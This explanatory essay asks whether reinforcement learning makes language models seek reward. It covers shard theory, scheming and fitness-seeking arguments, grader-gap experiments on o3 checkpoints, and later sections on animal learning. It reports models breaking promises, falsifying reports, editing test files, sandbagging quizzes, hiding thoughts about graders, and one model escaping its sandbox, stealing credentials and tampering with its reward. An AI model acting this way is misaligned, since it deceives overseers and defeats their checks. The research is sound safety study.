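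*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* summarises their main example, a baby that enjoys juice. The baby gets juice on its tongue, perhaps by accident, and the sugar triggers an innate reward circuit. That circuit cannot recognise a juice pouch, so it strengthens whatever the rest of the brain was doing shortly before. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, suggests the rule could be as crude as strengthening every computation from the last 30 seconds that was not already running just before that.

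One of those computations made the baby reach for the pouch in front of it, so the baby now reaches more readily whenever it sees a pouch. Moving around until a pouch comes into view is then rewarded too, as is keeping track of where the pouch might be. Together these tendencies form a juice shard, which steers the baby towards juice without referring to the circuit that created the shard.

Because a shard is active only in some contexts, someone who drinks too much might avoid bars because seeing alcohol would activate an otherwise dormant tendency. The overview also predicts that crude reinforcement creates many shards at once, since it somewhat strengthens anything the agent can represent that helps it get reward. Larger shards can come to act like parties in a negotiation. A student who dislikes their own egotism might turn down the most prestigious law school because they expect life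 there to make them more egotistical.

This is close to Miller and Dollard's account of infants and their mothers, and it also depends on having the right list of rewards. A milk shard would explain why Harlow's monkeys drank from the wire figure, but not why they clung to the cloth one.

The overview says the theory will probably not work out. It also says the theory doesn't explain well why people get better with age at learning from mistakes they made long ago. An innate circuit that strengthens whatever happened in the last half-minute should not improve as a person grows wiser.

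### Agents that plan for reward

The first premise does not hold for every kind of reinforcement learning. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE uses the basic policy-gradient rule, and PPO is a popular refinement that limits how much one update can change an action's probability.

A model-based agent, which predicts where its actions will lead, can also predict how much reward will follow and pick the action with the highest predicted reward. If such a robot predicts a reward of 1 for binning a can and 10 for pressing the button, it will press the button, even if it has never done so. Because predicted reward is part of how it makes decisions, it doesn't need to have been reinforced for thinking about reward.

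The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power and chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it. He expected his conclusions to hold for some agents that plan, and suspected that much depends on how heavily an agent relies on searching through options when it chooses.

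What a planning agent pursues also depends on what its reward predictor has learned. If the robot has only been rewarded when rubbish was in the bin, the predictor might give a high score to any future with rubbish in the bin and zero to pressing the button. The robot's experience would also fit a predictor that gave pressing the button a high score. Planning can therefore lead directly to reward-seeking, but it doesn't have to.

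Another reason to expect reward maximisers is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. One of them, value iteration, assigns a value to every situation and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. If the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, an agent following these values would eventually go there. Turner replies that such proofs assume the agent tries everything, and that a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

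He is right that the proofs barely apply to agents that explore only a small part of their world. But limited exploration preserves an agent's concern for the task only if reward always matches success at the task in the part it explores. With language models the two often differ, because graders make mistakes.

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so Turner's restriction doesn't exclude these models. However, a training algorithm without a planner can still produce a policy that plans. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can plan as it writes, and its plans can account for how a grader will score the answer. Whether it plans for reward then depends on what it was already inclined to think about, which is the subject of Turner's second premise.

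### Models that know about their graders

In 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined a company training a model called Alex with human feedback. She argued that training would push Alex to look as good as possible to the company's researchers, and to knowingly go against their intentions whenever that earned more reward. She called this "playing the training game."

Carlsmith (2023) made the idea more precise in *Scheming AIs*. A model has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and broadly how the world works. A situationally aware model is training-gaming if it deliberately aims at some part of the process that scores it. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews rather than make good widgets. He expects advanced models that work on the open internet to become situationally aware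 by default, because awareness helps with such work and the information is easy to find.

Turner has accepted much of this. In 2025 he added that in 2022 he had not understood how pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning. He wrote that training on human ratings may well strengthen these thoughts, and that experiments will have to settle the matter. This is a substantial concession because, for language models, the argument relied mostly on the second premise, and a model that has read about exams, graders and AI training could think about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning. The premise could still hold in a weaker form if such thoughts are rare or have little effect on what the model does.

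A model could also start with motives that concern neither the task nor the reward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Reward would then strengthen whatever this character tends to do. A conscientious Assistant might know all about graders and still try to help the user, as a good teacher can know about inspections without teaching for them.

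Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the structure of training does not determine what a model will want. But he thinks goals close to reward should be a leading hypothesis, because pursuing them leads to high reward, especially if the model understands its situation. Curiosity, by contrast, would eventually lead a model away from what its trainers reward.

How much this matters depends on how often the grader scores answers incorrectly. Suppose that in one of every 20 exercises, the coding model's hidden tests accept only a wrong answer. A model that tries only to write correct programs passes at most 95% of the exercises, while one that works out which answers the tests accept can pass them all. Training will strengthen the second approach, but only if the model tries it. If the tests were always right, both models would score the same and training would favor neither.

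### Motives that pay off on every task

Training can give a model a new motive even if the model has no reason to adopt one, because the algorithm changes the weights without the model's agreement. This is a difficulty for the third premise. The robot in Turner's example can stay away from the button, but a model in training cannot avoid being updated on its answers.

Mallen and Shlegeris developed this point in *The behavioral selection model* (2025), which treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence the more the model's actions would change without it. To predict whether training will strengthen a pattern, they identify the actions it favours and trace the effects of those actions through a causal diagram. For a coding model, the actions affect how many tests pass, which affects the reward, which in turn affects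 how much influence the pattern has when people use the finished model. A pattern is fit if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it.

In the simplest version of the diagram, where reward is the only thing that determines influence, three kinds of motivation are as fit as possible:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The model wants reward, or something else very close to what determines its influence.
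- **Scheming.** The model wants something that influence would help it get, such as power in the distant future, so it seeks influence as a means.
- **An optimal kludge.** The model has a collection of narrower motives and habits that together earn the highest possible reward.

The motives that developers intend are usually less fit than these, because a model that always follows instructions loses some reward when the grader is wrong. Developers can close this gap by changing the instructions to match what the grader rewards, which researchers call inoculation prompting. For example, if developers tell a model during training that it may exploit faulty tests, exploiting them no longer conflicts with following instructions.

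Mallen and Shlegeris also explain why a general motive might win out over a kludge. The coding model's habit of checking for leap years gains strength only on tasks that involve dates, while a tendency to work out what the grader will reward can gain strength on every task where it helps. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has no ready habit, but it may be able to work out which answer would score well. In that case, training strengthens the general motive before a specific habit forms. Similarly, in pretraining a model learns general patterns of language that help with many texts and doesn't just memorise each one.

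Turner anticipated part of this argument in 2022. He noted that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen its skill at mazes. But wanting to do what the user asked is just as general as wanting reward, and it earns less reward only where the grader and the user disagree.

A general motive also doesn't save a model from learning specific skills. A model that wants a high score must still learn how to sort dates, so the motive may replace only a small part of what the model would otherwise have to learn. Habits are also quicker to use than reasoning about a grader. And if developers rely on only a handful of grading methods, one narrow motive for each could be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this last possibility highly plausible.

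Their framework therefore doesn't predict a single outcome. They compare it to updating a prior with evidence. Fitness is the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes some motives more likely than others. They acknowledge that the order of events could matter too much for the framework to be useful. For example, if a model gets caught cheating a few times early on, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the framework leaves out the possibility that a model might change its motives by reflecting on them.

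### Why fitness-seeking might be likelier than scheming

Some of Turner's critics think an agent that cares about rubbish could still have a reason to seek reward. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical robot that wants to go to point B but gets rewards for going to point A. If it went to B during training, the algorithm would change the robot's goal, so it goes to A until training is over and then goes to B. This robot collects reward for the same reason Turner's robot avoids the button, which is to protect its values.

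Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer if it seeks reward in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He compares it to an employee who wants to compose music, but whose employer has connected their brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make them better at designing widgets. The employee might work hard at designing widgets, hoping that the machine won't change their love of music.

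Carlsmith points out that this may not work, because the machine keeps making adjustments even when the employee does well. If adjusting the employee's skills also affects their values, the love of music could change anyway. The strategy also makes sense only if the model expects enough power later to justify the effort. It isn't obvious that the strategy would protect the model's values or that the model would expect that much power. Carlsmith roughly estimates a 25% chance of scheming, assuming that the model is goal-directed and aware of its situation.

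Redwood Research thinks that models similar to reward-seekers are equally plausible, and groups them all as fitness-seekers. One example is the deployment influence-seeker, which wants to be the model that people end up using. It behaves like a reward-seeker on most tasks, but the two would act differently if developers gave them real control over their own reward inside a sealed environment. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals what it wants, whereas an influence-seeker should decline because developers would not want to release a model that maximized its own reward. A reward-seeker that doesn't believe the control is real might also decline.

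If developers respond by training against every model that takes the offer, they might end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that no longer trusts such offers. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that because developers inspect models before releasing them, a pure reward-seeker may not be the fittest model.

Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies to every task, which makes them simpler than a large collection of habits. But a schemer also has to remember that it seeks reward only as a means, and notice when a different course would serve its real goal better. If no such case arises in training, this reasoning goes unused. Redwood Research suggests that it may then gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward or influence for its own sake. This resembles functional autonomy, Allport's idea that a means can become an end.

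Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning uses. Suppose a network can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. A schemer that needs ten of them to decide that it should do well in training uses 0.1% of the available steps. It might save some capacity by having a simpler goal than, say, honesty. But if 1% of the network stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up only 0.0001% of the network. On these figures, the percentage used by the extra reasoning is a thousand times the percentage saved by the simpler goal. Carlsmith offers this only as a toy calculation, and the two percentages measure different resources.

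The same reasoning weakens the argument that we should expect reward-seeking because it is simpler. A capable model has to understand both the task and the grader whatever its goal, so aiming at either should take about the same capacity.

The main argument on the other side is that a vast number of long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, while few goals are close to reward. Carlsmith takes this counting argument seriously but notes that training can overcome a very large imbalance. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that earns high reward. If each update ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals, 100 updates would cancel the difference. But training can rule out schemers this way only if they score worse, and a very good schemer might lose almost no reward.

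### High reward without any idea of reward

These arguments show how reward-seeking could arise, but not that a model needs it to earn high reward. Højmark and colleagues expect more reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning, but they accept Turner's point that a model can consistently earn high reward without any concept of reward. The kind of kludge Mallen and Shlegeris describe could even earn the maximum reward.

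Training also stops long before any model reaches the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting kinds of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. These models' behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. The motives that training would favour in the long run may therefore be a poor guide to an actual model's motives.

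A model could even learn to satisfy faulty graders without caring about them. Suppose the coding model wants to do what its developers want, and it loses marks for not copying an expected answer into its program. Training might make it want the marks, or it might instead make it believe that developers want copied answers. The two resulting models would behave identically in training. If developers then convinced both models that they had never wanted copied answers, only the model with the mistaken belief would have a reason to stop.

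More varied training doesn't necessarily settle whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. Developers can usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding tasks where pursuing that goal leads to low scores. Højmark and colleagues point out that this fails with a competent reward-seeker, because it will work out what each new grader rewards and score well there too. High scores in training are therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute.

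### What each side predicts

A devaluation test could distinguish between the two positions. Suppose the coding model comes to believe that its grader now prefers programs written in a style that users dislike. The table shows what follows from Turner's original argument combined with shard theory, and what follows from the argument that general motives win out.

| Question | Turner's argument and shard theory | The generality argument |
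|---|---|---|
| Does the model adopt the grader's style? | Mostly not | Yes, without further training |
| What happens as reinforcement learning continues? | No steady rise in sensitivity to the grader | Sensitivity rises, especially if the tasks are varied |
| What happens on unfamiliar kinds of task? | Little or no effect | The model follows the grader there too |

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers should be quick to redirect, because they need only update their beliefs about what earns reward and can then work out how to act. If developers had always described their graders honestly, a sentence in the prompt might be enough to redirect them. A model that acts from habit would need new training to break the habit.

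Under shard theory, a model could still have a shard that is concerned with graders and is active only on tasks that look like its training. Evidence of reward-seeking from a single type of task would therefore fit both shard theory and the view that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Devaluing reward by telling the model that nobody is scoring its answers, then seeing whether it stops trying to please the grader, would be a poor test. A reward-seeker that treated every task as possible training would have done better in training than one that sometimes relaxed by mistake. Redwood Research therefore thinks reward-seekers may keep acting as if they were in training, however strong the evidence against it. Such a model would seem to be acting from habit in this test, but it would still adopt the new style if it came to believe that the grader's preference had changed.

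The experimenter could instead satisfy the model in advance, as researchers did when they let people eat a snack until they were full. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended preferences to hunger, which is now relatively cheap to satisfy. A model that cheats on tests to raise its score would have no reason to do so if it believed it would get full marks whatever it wrote, whereas a model that cheats out of habit would continue.

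A schemer would make any of these results harder to interpret, because it would adopt the grader's preferred style as long as a high score served its plans.

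## Tests for reward-seeking in trained language models

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported the best-known example of an agent that learned to pursue something other than its reward. The agent ran to the right through a game level instead of seeking the coin. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a research summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). The result supports Turner's claim that selecting an agent for reward need not make it want reward. But the agent saw only the game and could not have learned that a program was scoring it. A language model can learn that, so the result is weak evidence about what a language model will pursue.

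### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A simple way to test a coding model for reward-seeking would be to tell it in the prompt that its grader likes one style of code and its users like another. Højmark and colleagues give examples of how this test can mislead. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so, which makes a reward-seeker look loyal to its users. Another suspected that the grader's stated preference was a trap. A model may also disbelieve the prompt because some of its claims are odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop.

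Their alternative is contrastive synthetic-document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented texts. It works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. They write a matching description in which another party, such as users, prefers the longer for-loops.
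2. A language model extracts facts from each description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. A copy of the model under test trains on both sets of documents, about 20 million words and word fragments in all, by predicting the next one as in pretraining.
4. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader prefers for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
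5. Both copies write programs for the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *f* is the feature, such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* is its opposite. *G* is the grader, *D* is the other party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties' preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows users' preferences instead has a negative gap.

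This is a devaluation test like Adams and Dickinson's, with a grader's preferred style in place of the rats' pellets. The model learns separately that the grader no longer values the style, then writes programs without any feedback. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system complying, because the model might copy that behaviour.

The parallel is inexact because the rats' pellet became worthless, while a high score remains as attractive to a reward-seeker as before and only the way to get it changes. The test can therefore show that a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, but not why it wants to please the grader.

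Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because the model then cannot please both. A model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. A similar inference occurred in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

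To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy favoured the party it had learned to please. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other kinds of task, however, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and training had reduced this preference without reversing it. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for giving a single model an absolute score.

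### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions of preference. The pairs were drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The researchers tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these also tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying a compliance report, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

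Averaged over the 14 tasks, the copies sided with the grader more at later checkpoints, whichever party the documents set it against. When the documents set two other parties against each other, how much the copies favored one over the other changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular, rather than to every party's preferences equally.

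The researchers also examined whether the rise occurred just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. They found that neither this nor the other explanations they examined, such as longer reasoning, adequately accounted for it. The flat results for other parties do not fully rule out better absorption on their own, because a model with no preference between users and the EU law would have a gap near zero however well it remembered the documents.

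The rise was large on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding problems with a moral dilemma and on longer exercises in a realistic working environment. The researchers do not know why, but the models may have cared less about the grader there or recalled the documents less often. The weaker result on the realistic exercises matters because those exercises are closer to what people use coding models for.

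The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

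| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Invented articles about what the grader liked reduced the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises from 87% to 9%, which would not have happened if it were finishing tasks out of a habit unrelated to the grader. The late checkpoint was not following the leadership either, since it broke its promise most often when it believed that the leadership wanted honesty.

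The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. It became honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In one hand-picked transcript, a late copy recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs tests that will fail if it keeps its promise, and it breaks the promise. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

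These results match the prediction that a general concern for the grader will become dominant as training continues, and they count against Turner's original expectation that such a concern would usually stay weak. But they come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and are also consistent with a shard concerned with graders. The result with falsified reports suggests that the effect extends beyond coding style, although that task is also recognisably a test.

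The method also cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because both kinds of model would follow the grader in these experiments. Researchers could in principle separate them using documents implying that scores no longer affected which models developers kept or changed.

A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts. In the commenter's view, the evidence counts against models being pure reward maximisers but suggests that reinforcement learning can make capable models at least partly into fitness-seekers. That seems fair, because choosing between styles of code is very different from taking over the reward process.

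Future models may also recognize that their beliefs were implanted. Højmark and colleagues searched the outputs for signs that a model doubted its new beliefs and found no clear cases, but they are unsure whether this will last. One reader asked them whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it to decide what to reward in training. If developers did, models could learn to behave well whenever a belief seemed implanted, and the test would lose its value.

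### Models that learned to exploit their tests

Studying models that cheat is a useful check for reward-seeking, although cheating does not prove that a model seeks reward, and a reward-seeker may not cheat. Meinke (2026), who supervised the research on o3, gives an example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A coding model considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

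Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with automated tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. When Højmark and colleagues applied contrastive finetuning to the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

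The documents never mentioned editing test files. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit those files, the documents would not have led it to start writing the style of loop that its grader supposedly preferred. Training on exploitable tests therefore seems to have given it a broader tendency to please graders. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood Research's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The change may also have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's grader, users and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

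*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers put a model of the same class as Claude Opus through large-scale reinforcement learning in many real training environments that it could exploit. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

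A reward-seeker would steal an answer key if that gave it a new route to a high score. Tampering with the reward function goes further than anything in the o3 experiments, and is closer to what Turner meant by a reward optimiser. But the model also helped with requests about weapons and ransomware, which would not obviously raise its score. Either training had damaged more than its attitude to reward, or the model treated every request as a task that some grader would want it to complete. Anthropic chose the environments for their weaknesses, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, but is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

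### Thinking about graders without being asked

Reasoning models write out some of their thinking before they answer, so researchers can search it directly for thoughts about graders. In one test, a late o3 checkpoint was asked to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. For example, in a story about a company's falsified logs, the model might reason about whether another language model will check how believable its answer is. The paper uses tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception.

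Over the same training run, the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced a suspicion that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose steadily in the falsified-logs test, where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever or whatever it thought was assessing it.

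Metagaming is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the grader gap. A model might think about a grader and then ignore it, and in several tests o3's rate of misbehaviour hardly changed as metagaming rose. One test did show that incentives mattered. Talk of evaluation increased over training when a high score on a quiz would stop developers from releasing the model, but not when a low score would.

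A model can also take actions aimed at a grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint wrote reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The two checkpoints had nearly the same rates of both, so counting mentions of graders would have missed the difference that contrastive finetuning revealed.

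Other companies' models also show signs of unspoken awareness of grading. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers at Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is good evidence that the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

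OpenAI's study also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming, from late checkpoint to release | Misbehaviour, from late checkpoint to release |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score blocks release | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Logs that show a breach of the limits | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |

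In the quiz, misbehaviour means scoring badly on purpose, and in the last test it means falsifying the logs. Alignment training nearly eliminated the falsification, but metagaming barely fell on the coding task and more than doubled on the quiz. Even the improvement with the logs is ambiguous, because the model may have become honest for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. A researcher who worked on o3 commented on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the main open question is how far later training removes such reasoning and how far it only hides it, but was confident that training does not remove it completely.

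In ordinary use, metagaming seems rare. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding assistant and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down, and they come from different models, so they cannot show whether metagaming is more common in one product than in the other.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

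If reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking, the effect should appear in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3 during a course on AI alignment research. The o3 effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

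Size is one of several differences that might explain this. Olmo 3 is probably much smaller than o3. It has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, according to *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, while OpenAI has not published o3's size. A smaller model may have a vaguer idea of its grader, or be less able to connect what it read in a document with the program it is writing. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 is many times larger than gpt-oss-120b and responded less.

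The training also differed. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 learned from worked examples and then from pairs of better and worse answers. This may have given it settled habits that a fairly short period of reinforcement learning did little to change. The o3 checkpoints came from an OpenAI training run that probably used far more computing power. Højmark and colleagues also compared early and late stages of that run, whereas vigji compared Olmo before and after all of its reinforcement learning.

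The kind of finetuning is a less likely cause. The files vigji released include adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged, while Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights. But the same team also found large gaps in gpt-oss-120b, which they finetuned with adapters.

A null result from this method is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that, on a new model, it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up is poor. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. The result with Olmo would be stronger evidence if the same documents revealed a preference for the grader in a copy of Olmo trained to have one.

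Other research suggests that Olmo's reinforcement learning did affect how it reasons about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares the 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of this training. Olmo 3.1 mentioned about twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. This does not contradict vigji, since a model can recognize a test without trying to satisfy the grader. It suggests that awareness of evaluation can grow before, or without, any growth in reward-seeking.

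Olmo can learn to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a 7-billion-parameter Olmo that was trained on documents about exploiting rewards, then learned to do so and became one of their most misaligned models. The faults in a training environment may therefore matter more than the choice of model. If Olmo's original graders seldom rewarded a wrong answer, training would have done little to favour reward-seeking. That would reconcile the results from Olmo, o3 and the deliberately trained cheaters, but nobody has shown that the graders differed in this way.

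### Rewarding good behaviour

The same process that makes a model attend to its grader might also give it dispositions that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, that called for these traits. In one, a warehouse director with an important visit in 50 minutes wants brighter lights on 620 robots, which would require a risky software update. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring a model's response.

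These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, and ordinary reinforcement learning tasks made up the rest. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on ordinary tasks. On new conversations that tested the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406.

More importantly, the improvement carried over to other evaluations. The first model did better on 44 of 53, which covered matters such as deception, cheating and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The researchers judged 30 of the improvements statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Another model, whose extra data covered only health, improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests for cheating in code. This transfer is hard to explain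 as topic-specific habits, since giving careful medical advice and leaving test files alone have little in common on the surface.

One explanation is that the model acquired broad dispositions, such as honesty, and applied them to code. Another is that it learned what graders like. The criteria rewarded honest and cautious answers, as do many alignment evaluations. A reward-seeker could therefore have learned what graders in general favour, and avoided cheating even on tests designed to detect it because it expected graders to penalise it. Højmark and colleagues worry about this, citing a 2025 study by some of the same researchers in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

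In Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests of persistence, the model with the extra data resisted prompts that tried to steer it towards harmful behaviour better than the comparison model did. They also trained a model of each kind to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the one that had learned the beneficial traits held up better on alignment evaluations afterwards. These results somewhat favour the first explanation, because a pure reward-seeker should have little attachment to honesty once it has reason to think that graders want something else. But the harmful training might not have changed the model's beliefs about graders outside medicine, in which case a reward-seeker would still have answered honestly on other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that more research is needed to find out what causes the greater persistence.

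Contrastive finetuning could test this more directly. Researchers could train copies of both models on documents in which graders reward confident fabrication while users and developers want the truth, and other copies on documents describing the reverse. If the model with the beneficial traits stayed honest under both beliefs, its honesty would not depend on what it believes graders reward. If it began to invent sources when it thought graders approved, its earlier training would have taught it mainly to produce what graders approve of.

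## How starting tendencies shape what reward teaches

Two learners can receive the same rewards and acquire different dispositions because they start with different tendencies. Animal psychologists found evidence of this in the 1960s, when some combinations of cue, act and reward proved easy to teach and others almost impossible. In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner acquire one disposition rather than another when both fit its training equally well. A strategy's prior is how likely a model is to use that strategy before reinforcement learning begins. If reward-seeking has a very low prior, training may never produce it, even where it would be rewarded.

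### What animals were ready to learn

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click whenever they licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others an electric shock. In later tests of each cue alone, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but still drank plain water that came with the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse. One cue cannot simply have been more noticeable than the other, since the rats learned to avoid each cue after only one of the two punishments.

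In related experiments, rats learned to avoid a flavour even when illness came an hour or more after the drink. A rat normally couldn't be trained to press a lever if the reward came that late. In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman used such results to argue that evolution had given animals preparedness. Bosmans and colleagues later applied this idea to infants and their parents.

Species differ in which associations they learn easily. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was blue and sour, then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail, which find their food largely by sight, avoided blue water even more strongly than sour. This is a clear case of inductive bias, because the two species had the same cues and the same illness but learned different things.

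Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained thousands of animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food. The pigs worked eagerly at first, but after some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig became so slow that it didn't earn enough food in a day. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, sometimes for minutes, as raccoons do with food.

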